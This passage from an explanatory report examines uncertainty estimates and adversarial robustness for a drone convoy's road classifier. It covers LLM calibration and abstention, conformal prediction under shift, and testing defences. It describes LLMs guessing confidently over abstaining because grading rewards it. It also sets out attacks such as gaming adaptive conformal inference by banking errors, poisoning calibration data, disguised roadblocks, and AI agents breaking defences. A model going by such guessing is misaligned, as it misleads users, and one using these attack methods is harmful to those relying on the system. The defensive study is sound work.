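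Stated confidence is also hard to compare between models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested how well models read values from chart images, with 102 answers per model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 97.1 percent right, with an average stated confidence of 97.9. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 84.3 percent right, with an average stated confidence of 97.8, so its error rate was about five times as high at nearly the same confidence. The test was small and had a single author, who works at a company, but reading images is close to what the convoy needs.

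A model's confidence is more reliable when someone outside the model calibrates it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.16 to 0.27 for the stated confidence of four models, compared with 0.03 to 0.11 for confidence that the researchers calibrated themselves. An owner with labelled examples can also use stated confidence as the score in conformal prediction, instead of relying on the number directly. But few developers publish the figures an owner would need to compare models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports for nine recent models and found no calibration results.

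The wording of an answer is a weaker signal of uncertainty than a number. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with downloadable weights on 142 factual questions, each asked once in full and once without the detail that identified the subject, as in "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer in 33.7 percent of the incomplete cases. Among the questions they answered, the error rate rose from 39.1 percent for complete questions to 52.0 percent for incomplete ones. Three quarters of all wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think", and hedging separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56. The models used little or no step-by-step reasoning, so these figures may not apply at higher reasoning settings.

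However, more reasoning does not necessarily help models abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and found that extra reasoning training reduced abstention by 24 percent on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models showed internal signs of recognising an unsolvable problem but still failed to abstain.

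Newer models differ widely in how often they abstain rather than give a wrong answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and does not penalise abstention. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79 percent right and a net score of 67, which implies that about 12 percent of its answers were wrong. It therefore gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it did not get right, compared with 4 percent for a version of Gemini 4. An owner who can send a doubtful photograph to an analyst may prefer a model that knows less but abstains more reliably.

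*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucinations to the way developers train and grade models. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, more than abstaining would.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, changed the rewards to 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and an intermediate value *c* for abstaining. A model that maximises its expected reward should then answer only when its chance of being right exceeds *c*. Ordinary training with these rewards was fragile: in a maze task, every value of *c* from 0.3 upwards produced a model that always took the safe exit. Once a model almost always abstains, it gets almost no signal that would teach it to try again. Arora and colleagues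 instead maximised

(1 − *c*) × log P(right) + *c* × log(1 − P(wrong))

which keeps the signal strong, because the first term falls without limit as the chance of a right answer approaches zero. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, errors fell from 79.1 to 8.9 percent at *c* = 0.8, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. These figures also imply that the cautious model abstained on at least 73 percent of the problems. It was a small model on a hard test, and a convoy whose classifier abstained that often would stay at the depot.

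### Maps, trajectories and rare cases

The planner needs a map of all 20 segments, and two labels per segment allow about a million maps. If each segment's set is wrong 5 percent of the time, a mission has one wrong set on average. The owner can instead calibrate on whole missions, scoring each past mission by the largest of its 20 segment scores. With 999 missions and the 950th smallest score as the threshold, all 20 sets are right in 95 percent of missions. This takes 19,980 labelled photographs and produces larger sets. If eight segments end up with both labels, 256 maps remain possible, and the sets do not show that one flood would block all eight segments together.

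A common shortcut for complex outputs is to treat the prediction as a list of numbers with a multivariate bell curve around it. The National Academies say this is often a poor fit. For example, if a truck ahead of the convoy may turn left or right at a fork, a bell curve centred between the two roads makes the field in the middle the most likely place to find it. Written output is also difficult, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider calibration for open-ended text an unsolved problem because many different answers can be right and researchers have not agreed on how to define confidence or correctness.

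Conformal risk control extends the guarantee to other kinds of loss, such as the share of blocked segments that a map misses. In the form that Zargarbashi and colleagues give, the owner makes the predictions more cautious until

(total loss on the calibration missions + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

for losses between 0 and 1. With 999 missions and a limit of 5 percent, the total loss may be at most 49. This limit is again an average, so 49 missions that miss every blocked segment satisfy it as well as 490 missions that each miss a tenth.

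Because blocked roads are rare, the owner can save effort by seeking out examples instead of waiting for them to turn up in random photographs. A separate threshold for blocked roads remains valid as long as the collected examples are exchangeable with the blocked roads on real missions. Photographs of past floods may meet that condition, but staged roadblocks and computer-generated images probably don't, and they may be all the owner has for the rarest kinds of blockage. Researchers don't yet have a way to use such substitutes to guarantee a miss rate on real blocked roads.

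## Keeping uncertainty estimates valid under change and attack

Split conformal prediction guarantees 95 percent coverage only if the calibration photographs and the mission photographs are exchangeable. In the earlier example, 5 percent of the calibration scores lay above the threshold of 0.82. If the wet season lowers the probability the classifier gives the right label, so that 20 percent of the new scores lie above 0.82, coverage falls to 80 percent while the software still reports 95. An opponent can do more damage with a disguise. If it makes the classifier give every blocked segment more than an 82 percent probability of being clear, coverage of blocked segments falls to zero.

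Several methods repair the guarantee. They differ mainly in what the owner has to know about the change.

### Reweighting the calibration data

Weighted conformal prediction suits changes the owner can measure. It gives each calibration photograph a weight, the ratio of its probability under the new conditions to its probability under the old ones, and computes the threshold from the weighted scores. For example, floods might appear in 5 percent of the calibration photographs but in half of the new ones taken in the wet season. Each flood photograph in the calibration set then gets a weight of 0.50/0.05 = 10, and each of the others gets 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53. In a set of 1,000, the 50 flood photographs together count as much as the other 950, so a few unusual flood photographs can shift the threshold.

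*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) points out that weighting requires the owner to know the ratio or estimate it very accurately, and requires the relation between inputs and labels to stay the same. A change in the weather may satisfy both conditions, but an opponent will satisfy neither. Nobody will tell the owner how often disguised roadblocks will appear, and a disguise changes the relation between inputs and labels, because a photograph that used to mean a clear road now means a blocked one. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) found that weighting did not restore the coverage that network intrusion detectors lost when traffic was altered as an attacker might alter it.

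### Adjusting the error level during use

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in the same paper, requires no knowledge of the change. It replaces the fixed error level with a working level and updates it after every input:

a(t+1) = a(t) + g × (a − err(t))

Here a is the target error level, a(t) the working level and g the step size. The term err(t) is 1 if the latest set missed the true label and 0 if it did not. An error lowers the working level, which makes later sets larger, and a correct set raises it slightly. Gibbs and Candès proved that on any sequence of inputs, even one that an opponent chooses, the average error over T inputs differs from the target by at most

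(max(a(1), 1 − a(1)) + g) / (T × g)

With a = 0.05, g = 0.01 and a working level that starts at 0.05, this is 96/T. After 1,000 inputs, the average may still be off by 9.6 percentage points. Reducing that to one point takes 9,600 inputs, or 480 missions.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of share prices, with a target of 90 percent. Its coverage, averaged over two-year windows, differed from the target by no more than chance would explain. A fixed error level failed badly for some shares, including those of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The test did not include an adversary manipulating prices to defeat the method.

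An opponent who knows the update rule can exploit it. With a = 0.05 and g = 0.01, each correct set raises the working level by 0.0005 and each error lowers it by 0.0095. The opponent first leaves the roads alone for 1,000 easy photographs, or 50 missions, and the working level climbs from 0.05 to 0.55. The opponent then puts up disguised roadblocks. The working level has to fall to zero before every set contains both labels, which takes 0.55/0.0095, or about 58, consecutive errors. The total is then 58 errors in 1,058 photographs, or 5.5 percent, which is well within the guarantee.

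The first 1,000 photographs must be easy enough that the shrinking sets still contain the right label, as might happen on a long run of dry, open roads. Some of the 58 errors would be empty sets, which the planner can treat as a warning, but the dangerous errors are blocked segments with the set {clear}.

Changing the step size does not remove the problem, because the opponent still saves up one error for every 19 correct sets. A larger step limits how many errors can be saved, since the working level cannot rise much above 1. With g = 0.05, the longest run is about 21 errors. But at that step size, a single error cuts the working level from 5 percent to 0.25 percent, and nearly every set contains both labels until the level recovers.

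Later versions react faster to shifts. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds on coverage over short periods that adapt to the size of the shift. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also revises the errors calculated for earlier inputs, but it keeps the same update rule and has only that rule's long-run guarantee.

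Tight control of the long-run average error also has a drawback when nothing has changed. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) studies methods that keep the average error after T steps within a constant times 1/T^β of the target on every sequence. Adaptive conformal inference with a fixed step size has β = 1, the strictest case, and its prediction sets keep swinging between too small and too large even under stable conditions. The paper proves that some such drawback is unavoidable when β is above 1/2 and avoidable otherwise.

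Even a perfect method's error count varies by chance. At a 5 percent error level, it makes 500 errors in 10,000 inputs on average, with a standard deviation of about 22. If a rule allows less variation than this, the method must keep departing from the correct prediction sets to stay within the limit. With β = 1/2 and a constant of 1, the rule allows 100 excess errors in 10,000 inputs, and an opponent could concentrate them all on one day.

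All these methods need a true label after each input, but the convoy seldom gets one. If the software counted every unchecked segment as correct, the working level would rise by 0.0005 each time, and the classifier would become less cautious without evidence that it should.

### Prediction sets that allow for altered images

Robust conformal prediction accounts for small alterations in advance and needs no labels from the field. The threat model limits the opponent to changing an image by at most a distance *r*, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to pixel values between 0 and 1. For each label, the method finds the lowest score the label could have on any image within *r* of the one received, and includes the label in the prediction set if that score is at or below the threshold.

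Gendler and colleagues introduced this approach in 2022. They found the lowest score by randomized smoothing, which averages a model's output over many copies of an image, each with different random noise. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, give the formula. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and a label's average score is *s*, its average score before the alteration was at least

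Φ(Φ⁻¹(*s*) − *r*/*σ*)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Take *r* = 0.25 and *σ* = 0.5, and suppose "blocked" has an average score of 0.90. Before the alteration the score could have been as low as 0.78. With a threshold of 0.82, the ordinary method leaves "blocked" out of the set and the robust method includes it.

The averaging is slow. According to *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025), the early methods needed about 10,000 noisy copies of each image to produce acceptably small sets. At a tenth of a second per copy, the convoy's 20 photographs would take five and a half hours. A later method needs about 200 copies per image, which would take about seven minutes for the convoy.

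The one-sample method needs only one noisy copy of each photograph, so the 20 photographs take two seconds. It adds the same kind of noise once to each calibration photograph and once to the new one, so they remain exchangeable and the ordinary guarantee holds for the noisy photographs. The smoothing formula then limits how far an alteration can reduce the probability of coverage. To keep 90 percent coverage under attack with *r* = 0.25 and *σ* = 0.5, the owner calibrates for Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.90) + 0.5), or 96.3 percent. By the same calculation, the convoy's limit of one miss in 1,000 blocked segments tightens to one in about 6,000, so the owner needs at least 6,000 calibration photographs of blocked roads instead of 999.

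This guarantee holds on average over the random noise. If the software reuses the same noise, an opponent who has read it from a captured drone can design an alteration that exploits it and breaks the coverage. The sets also vary more between draws of noise than those from the slower methods, so the same photograph might get {clear} on one run and both labels on another.

Massena and colleagues avoid noise by using networks with a known Lipschitz constant *L*, a limit on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. An alteration of size *r* changes a score by at most *L* × *r*, so subtracting that amount gives the lowest possible score. The owner has to train this special type of network and cannot simply add the method to an existing classifier. Massena and colleagues also found an error in a theorem by Gendler and colleagues about how much coverage ordinary prediction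 sets keep under attack. They replaced the theorem with a bound that holds for all attack sizes at once but needs a second set of labelled photographs.

The table gives results from Zargarbashi and colleagues for the one-sample method and from Massena and colleagues for the other two. The target was 90 percent coverage under attack, but the table shows coverage on unaltered images. CIFAR-10 contains small images with 10 possible labels, and ImageNet has 1,000 labels.

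| Method | Images | Radius | Coverage | Average labels per set | Model runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sample | CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 96.6% | 3.7 | 1 |
| One-sample | CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 99.0% | 5.3 | 1 |
| One-sample | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 100% | 10 | 1 |
| One-sample | ImageNet | 0.06 | 92.1% | 14 | 1 |
| Lipschitz-bounded | ImageNet | 0.02 | 97.4% | 111 | 1 |
| Earlier smoothing method (CAS) | ImageNet | 0.02 | 100% | 1,000 | 1,024 |

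The networks differ, so the rows do not rank the methods exactly, but they show how quickly the sets grow. At a radius of 0.75, every CIFAR-10 set contained all ten labels, so it included the correct label but did not narrow the choice. The gain in speed is much clearer. The Lipschitz-bounded method took 0.012 seconds per image, compared with 7.9 seconds for the earlier smoothing method. With a large model, the one-sample method processed 5,000 ImageNet images in under three minutes, while a smoothing method that used 128 copies per image took almost six hours.

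In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi and colleagues apply a similar idea to certificates, which prove that a model's label stays the same for every alteration within a radius. Certifying one image by randomized smoothing takes about 2,000 model runs. Their proxy certificate replaces the proof with a confidence check on a single noisy copy of the image. They set the check's cut-off so that, on average, in at most 5 percent of all cases, the proxy approves a label that an attack has flipped. Setting the cut-off takes a few hundred unlabelled photographs, which helps an owner who has few checked examples.

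On ImageNet, with a radius of 0.14, the proxy approved 56 percent of images and the full certificate approved 70 percent. The false approval rate was 2.3 percent. Including the runs needed to choose the label, the number of model runs per image fell from 2,000 to 51, which for the convoy means under two minutes instead of more than an hour. At a radius of 0.5, the proxy approved only 29 percent of images.

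An approval means that an attack probably has not changed the label, but the label may still be wrong. Because blocked roads are rare, the proxy could wrongly approve every one and still meet the 5 percent limit.

### Calibrating on attacked data

If the owner can imitate the attack accurately and applies it to the calibration photographs, calibration and mission data are exchangeable again and the ordinary coverage guarantee holds. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, studied what happens when the owner misjudges the attack's strength. Their analysis shows that coverage stays within a chosen band, such as 87 to 93 percent for a target of 90, over a continuous range of attack strengths. Calibrating against a stronger attack moves this range upwards but does not widen it, so the owner still needs a roughly correct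 estimate of the attack's strength. Their experiments used a simple attack that alters each image in a single step, and an attack that takes many steps might be more effective.

Li's experiments included such an opponent, who could query the detector's score for the true label and adjust the traffic after each reply. This reduced coverage by up to 19 percentage points, even though the detector had been calibrated on altered traffic. Li then restricted the detector to features that the attacker could not change, directly or indirectly. In 180 attempts the attack never altered these features, so it could not affect coverage, but accuracy was 7 to 14 percentage points lower than with all features. This remedy is harder to apply to the convoy. The opponent can't alter an old terrain map, but the map doesn't show yesterday's roadblock. Detecting the roadblock takes a recent photograph, and the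 opponent can change what the photograph shows by disguising the roadblock.

### Attacks on the confidence score

An opponent can also attack the measure of uncertainty. An overconfidence attack makes a doubtful photograph look certain, so nobody checks it. An underconfidence attack makes good photographs look doubtful, which overloads the analyst or keeps the convoy at the depot. According to *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024), Galil and El-Yaniv were the first to study such attacks, raising the confidence of wrong answers and lowering that of right ones without changing any label, so that a user would notice nothing.

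Attackers can also enlarge conformal prediction sets, as Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*. Their attack tries to make the model score as many wrong labels as possible above the true one, so the attacker doesn't need to know the error level the model's owner chose. On three image datasets, it produced larger sets than earlier attacks did, and training the model against it reduced the effect. With only two labels, it is the same as an ordinary attack on the classifier, because both push the wrong label above the right one.

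Adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately altered images, turns out to limit attacks on confidence as well. In the published version of their paper, Ledda and colleagues explain why for the case of two labels. If the true probability of a label is *z* and an attack can shift the model's probability by *β*, the best prediction for a model that expects the attack is

*z* − *β*(2*z* − 1)

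If a segment is clear with probability 95 percent and *β* is 0.1, this gives a confidence of 86 percent. Adversarial training therefore makes a model underconfident, and an attack has to offset that underconfidence before it can make the model overconfident.

Ledda and colleagues tested 23 adversarially trained classifiers, changing each pixel value by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, 14 of the 15 models were underconfident, one of them by 39 percentage points. The overconfidence attack made five of the 15 overconfident, by at most 6 points. Adversarial training gave weaker protection on ImageNet, where the attack made four of the eight models overconfident by 12 to 28 points.

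The drawback of this protection is that a planner that receives 86 percent instead of 95 will send the drone back more often. An owner who corrects the underconfidence by temperature scaling probably gives up part of the protection. The protection can also fail on unfamiliar objects. Ledda and colleagues measured how often a model was less certain about an image from an unfamiliar class than about one from a familiar class. For one model, the attack reduced this from 84 percent of comparisons to 35 percent, so the model was usually more certain about the unfamiliar object.

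### Corrupted calibration data

Every method in this section that uses calibration data assumes that the data are sound. If an opponent replaced the 49 hardest of the 999 photographs in the earlier example with very easy ones, the 950th smallest score, which sets the threshold, would be the one that used to rank 901st. Coverage would then fall to about 90 percent.

The separate threshold for blocked roads is much more fragile, because with 999 photographs it equals the largest score. If the opponent replaces the hardest photograph with an easy one, the second-largest score becomes the threshold and the expected miss rate doubles. The opponent can instead put "blocked" into nearly every set by adding one photograph of an obviously clear road labeled "blocked".

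If at most *k* photographs are corrupt, they can move the threshold by at most *k* ranks, so the owner can compensate by choosing a score *k* ranks higher. For the 5 percent level and *k* = 20, that means using the 970th smallest score instead of the 950th, which makes the sets somewhat larger. The threshold for blocked roads is already at the highest rank, so allowing for ten corrupt photographs there would require at least 10,999 photographs of blocked roads.

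Qian and Xing describe a stronger defense, a 2025 method by Scholten and Günnemann that trains several models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions. It provably protects against both poisoned training data and altered inputs, but such methods have to assume a limit on how much the opponent can corrupt.

That limit is hard to justify when the calibration photographs come from the contested roads. The opponent can spend months building only crude, obvious roadblocks, which the classifier recognises with high confidence. The owner photographs them, labels them correctly and calculates a threshold that suits crude roadblocks. The opponent then switches to disguised ones. Checks on file integrity would find nothing wrong, because nobody has broken into a computer or falsified a label.

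### Attacks larger than the guarantee

The robust methods cover changes much smaller than those an opponent can make to a road. Suppose a photograph measures 224 by 224 pixels, and a painted tarpaulin changes a patch of 30 by 30 pixels by half the brightness range in all three colours. The patch covers less than 2 percent of the image, but the change has size √(30 × 30 × 3) × 0.5, or about 26. That is roughly 100 times the radius of 0.25, at which the CIFAR-10 sets already averaged 3.7 of 10 labels. Smoothing could cover such a change only with noise strong enough to hide the road.

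A more useful threat model would describe what the opponent can build, such as a tarpaulin of up to 20 square metres in any pattern, seen from any height at which the drone flies. The methods above do not guarantee coverage under such alterations. Adaptive conformal inference places no limit on the alteration, but it needs prompt labels and allows long runs of errors. The one-sample and Lipschitz-bounded methods need no labels from the field, but they protect only against small pixel changes and assume that the unaltered scenes still resemble the calibration data. The convoy needs a method that protects against large physical changes without prompt labels and still outputs a single label for most clear roads.

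## Testing a model against deliberately altered inputs

The prediction sets in the previous section grow quickly because small changes to an image can greatly change a classifier's output. Adversarial training makes a classifier less sensitive to such changes. Testers then attack the trained model to measure the remaining sensitivity, and the main difficulty is making the attacks strong enough to reveal it.

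### Training against the worst allowed change

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss, a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the right label. In ordinary training, engineers use the images as they are. In adversarial training, they first alter each image in the most harmful way the threat model allows, and then lower the loss on the altered version. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write this as a min-max problem:

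min over *θ* of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) ]

Here *f* is the model with weights *θ*, *x* is an image with true label *y*, *δ* is the change to the image, *S* is the set of allowed changes, and *L* is the loss. In the usual test on CIFAR-10, *S* contains every change that alters each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

Suppose the convoy's classifier gives a photograph of a blocked road a 95 percent probability of "blocked". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, about 0.05, so ordinary training barely adjusts the weights in response to this photograph. If the worst allowed change to the photograph cuts the probability to 20 percent, the loss rises to about 1.61, and adversarial training adjusts the weights until changes of that size raise the loss less.

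Finding the worst change exactly would take too long, so engineers approximate it. Bartoldson and colleagues move each image ten small steps in a direction that raises the loss, and cut back any pixel change that exceeds the limit. Each training step then takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, so a two-day run becomes an 18-day run. Their best model also needed 300 million synthetic images. The extra computation is a bigger obstacle with larger images, and *Generalist++* (2025) reduced the ten steps to three for ImageNet.

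Because a ten-step search is only an approximation, a model can learn to resist it and still fail against a better search. Testers therefore need stronger attacks than the ones the engineers used in training.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The average loss of accuracy ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points across four benchmarks and was 8.5 points on ImageNet. The most robust CIFAR-10 model labels 93.6 percent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5 percent for the best ordinary model.

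Whether a robust classifier is worth its lower accuracy on unaltered photographs depends on which errors matter. Suppose an ordinary classifier misclassifies 1 percent of unaltered photographs and all attacked ones, while a robust classifier misclassifies 7 percent and 25 percent. If the opponent attacks one of the convoy's 20 segments, the ordinary classifier makes an average of 19 × 0.01 + 1 = 1.19 errors per mission and the robust one makes 19 × 0.07 + 0.25 = 1.58. The robust classifier makes more errors in total, but it gets the attacked segment, which is probably the bridge, right three times out of four.

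Engineers often compress a model to fit the drone's small computer by storing its weights as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers. Savva, Demirel and colleagues (2026) warn in *Enhancing Resilience, Efficiency, and Trustworthiness of Edge AI in Safety-Critical Systems (GuardAI)*, a paper on an EU research project, that this compression significantly reduces the benefit of adversarial training. Testers should therefore attack the compressed version that the drone will run.

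### Counting only the inputs that survive every attack

A sound test has four steps:

1. Fix the threat model before choosing any attack.
2. Run several attacks that search in different ways. Some follow the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, while others use only the model's replies.
3. Adapt at least one attack to the defence. If the model blurs every photograph before classifying it, the attack has to take the blurring into account.
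4. Count an input as robust only if the model labels it correctly without any change and after every attack.

Suppose testers run attacks A and B on 1,000 photographs. The classifier still labels 620 correctly after attack A and 600 after attack B, but only 540 after both.

| | Survives B | Fails B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives A | 540 | 80 | 620 |
| Fails A | 60 | 320 | 380 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

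The measured robust accuracy is 54 percent, the share of photographs the model gets right under both attacks. It is lower than both the 60 percent left by the stronger attack and the 61 percent average because an opponent can pick whichever attack works on a given photograph. Testers have to record the result for each photograph, since the totals for the two attacks are consistent with the model getting anywhere from 220 to 600 photographs right under both.

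With 1,000 photographs chosen at random, the 54 percent figure has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. That margin accounts for the sampling of photographs but not for the choice of attacks. Adding a third attack could lower the figure by any amount but could not raise it, so this kind of test gives an upper estimate.

Attacks differ substantially in which inputs they succeed on. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compared two attacks that change only a few pixels, using 13 combinations of CIFAR-10 model and pixel limit. The first attack succeeded in 455 cases where the second failed, and the reverse happened in 263. A tester who ran only the first attack, the better of the two, would have counted those 263 cases as robust.

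### How weak tests made defences look strong

Many defences performed well in tests because of gradient masking. Gradient-based attacks use the model's gradient to choose how to alter an image. A defence can flatten the gradient or make it random without moving the point at which the label changes. The attack then fails and the defence appears robust, but an opponent who searches in another way can still find an altered image that changes the label.

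*Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of research on robustness testing, describes how often later tests have found defences to be weaker than first reported. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke seven defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. In 2020 Croce and Hein combined four attacks into an automatic test called AutoAttack and used it on more than 50 defended models. Measured robust accuracy fell in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

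Guo and colleagues later built an attack that did more damage than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Li and colleagues found in 2025 that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under certain settings, so even a model trained by a respected method needs checking.

Defences that rely on randomness are particularly easy to overrate. Purification, for example, adds random noise to an incoming image and then uses an image generator to remove the noise, ideally along with the attack. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues showed in 2025 that earlier tests had calculated the gradient through the generator incorrectly and had tried too few random draws. Once they corrected both mistakes, the protection collapsed, even when the model took a majority vote over several runs.

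In work from the GuardAI project, Savva and colleagues report that a faster form of purification, suited to a drone's computer, raised robust accuracy from 55.7 to 74.3 percent under strong adaptive attacks. Those attacks used an approximate gradient, one of the weaknesses Kassis and colleagues identified. The convoy's owner should want the test repeated with exact gradients before relying on the figure.

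The same project tested whether adding an infrared camera helps when the ordinary camera is under attack. The attack was random noise, which is a much weaker test than a change someone has searched for to fool the model. Even so, the combined detection score of the two cameras fell from 53.3 to 20.9 percent, only slightly above the ordinary camera's 16.2 percent alone.

Some signs of gradient masking are easy to check. An attacker who knows the whole model should do at least as well as one who sees only its outputs, so if the second attacker does better, the gradient is misleading. Talluri's software combines a check like this with two others and flagged 11 of 12 models known to mask their gradients. With only 12 models, the true detection rate could be as low as 64 percent.

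Testing a single kind of change can also overstate robustness. Dai and colleagues tried nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths on 16 models. When the attacker could choose the worst combination for each model, accuracy was below that of random guessing. The convoy's opponent is equally free to change a roadblock's colour, outline or angle.

Adapting an attack to each defence takes skilled people a long time, but AI agents can do part of the work. In a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and colleagues, one agent broke 75 percent of defences written as exercises but only 13 percent of those in researchers' real code. Another agent broke 54 percent and 21 percent, respectively. AI models have become much better at programming since then, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now. Making adaptive attacks easier helps the opponent as much as it helps the convoy's owner with testing.

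### RobustBench and human performance

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defended image classifiers with AutoAttack. Its maintainers restrict which kinds of model can enter, because a fixed test is accurate only for defences that do not interfere with it. They also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks and want to show the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each model.

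The top CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 survey of the leaderboard has a robust accuracy of 75.28 percent. The record was about 71 percent before Bartoldson and colleagues raised it to 73.71 percent in 2024. On ImageNet, the usual limit is 4 brightness levels instead of 8. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four leading ImageNet models, the best of which reached 62.3 percent.

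The best CIFAR-10 model therefore fails on about one attacked image in four. The convoy's first, lenient requirement was about 250 times stricter, allowing one miss in 1,000 blocked segments. CIFAR-10 images are a rough stand-in for photographs of roads, but no plausible adjustment for that difference would close so large a gap.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how people would do on the same test. Three members of their team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best model and got about 64 percent right. If people labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46 percent. The attacks were designed to fool the model, so the estimate does not show how people would do on images designed to fool them.

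People fell short of 100 percent because some attacks had changed what the image showed. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the labelled object was no longer recognisable or another object seemed to have taken its place. Without those images, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.49 percent and the human estimate to 96.46 percent.

Leaving out invalid images makes sense for a benchmark, where the label is supposed to describe the picture, but it would be a mistake for the convoy. Even if an opponent alters a photograph so thoroughly that a person would also call the road clear, the road is still blocked, so the owner has to count that photograph as a failure.

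More computing power alone will not bring models to human-level robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues calculated from hundreds of training runs that matching estimated human accuracy with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time. Their formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off at about 90 percent, close to the human figure.

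A model with high robust accuracy can still classify images differently from people. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures that two robust models confidently labeled differently, for example as a lion and a race car. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four models tested agreed with individual people in 48.6 to 51.3 percent of cases, while the other participants' majority choice matched a person's answer about 86 percent of the time.

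The figures near 50 percent partly follow from the design. The two models in a pair always gave different answers, so exactly one of them agreed with each person, and the average over all four models had to be 50 percent. Results from 17 other robust models, which were not used to make the pictures, are more informative. These models agreed with people 67.3 percent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 percent of the time. An opponent might therefore find a roadblock that any driver would recognize but that a classifier with an excellent RobustBench score would label as open road.

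### Altered objects in front of real cameras

RobustBench assumes that the attacker can set every pixel. An attacker on the road instead places an object in front of a camera, and distance, light and viewing angle change what the camera records. Researchers have studied this kind of attack mostly with traffic signs, because cars already read them.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial car's camera system under real driving conditions. Wang, Xie and colleagues ran the first large test on several commercial cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a study for the 2025 security conference NDSS. They took published methods for hiding a stop sign or speed limit sign from a camera, used publicly available AI models to design the attacks, and tried them on four car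 models from leading brands.

The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack, public model and car. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers. Poor copies of the attacks do not explain the difference, because when Wang and colleagues repeated the original experiments on the original models, their versions did about as well as the published ones or better.

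They suggest that the cars' memory is a major reason. Once a commercial system detects a sign, it remembers the sign until the car has passed it, so an attack that hides a sign must succeed every time the camera could detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90 percent chance of working at each, its chance of hiding the sign throughout is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates of some attacks fell from between 50 and 90 percent to 6.6 percent or less, even for an attacker with full knowledge of the model.

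Memory has the opposite effect on fake signs, which need to fool the camera only once. If a fake has an independent 10 percent chance of working at each of ten moments, it has a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of working at least once.

The convoy could copy the idea by taking five photographs of each segment and treating the segment as blocked if any of them shows a roadblock. This helps only against a disguise that fails from some angles, and it produces more false alarms. If the classifier wrongly marks 2 percent of photographs of clear segments as blocked, using five independent photographs raises the false alarm rate to 9.6 percent per segment, or nearly two segments per mission. An opponent could also delay the convoy with a cheap decoy that looks like a roadblock in just one photograph.

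The low success rate on commercial cars should not reassure the convoy's owner much. The attackers in that study had no access to the cars' models, but the convoy's opponent has captured a drone and can test attacks on its classifier. The low rate is also an average. Only two combinations worked, but they included attacks that succeeded every time, and an opponent who can try 30 combinations in advance will use one of those.

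### What the US military's testers can and cannot find

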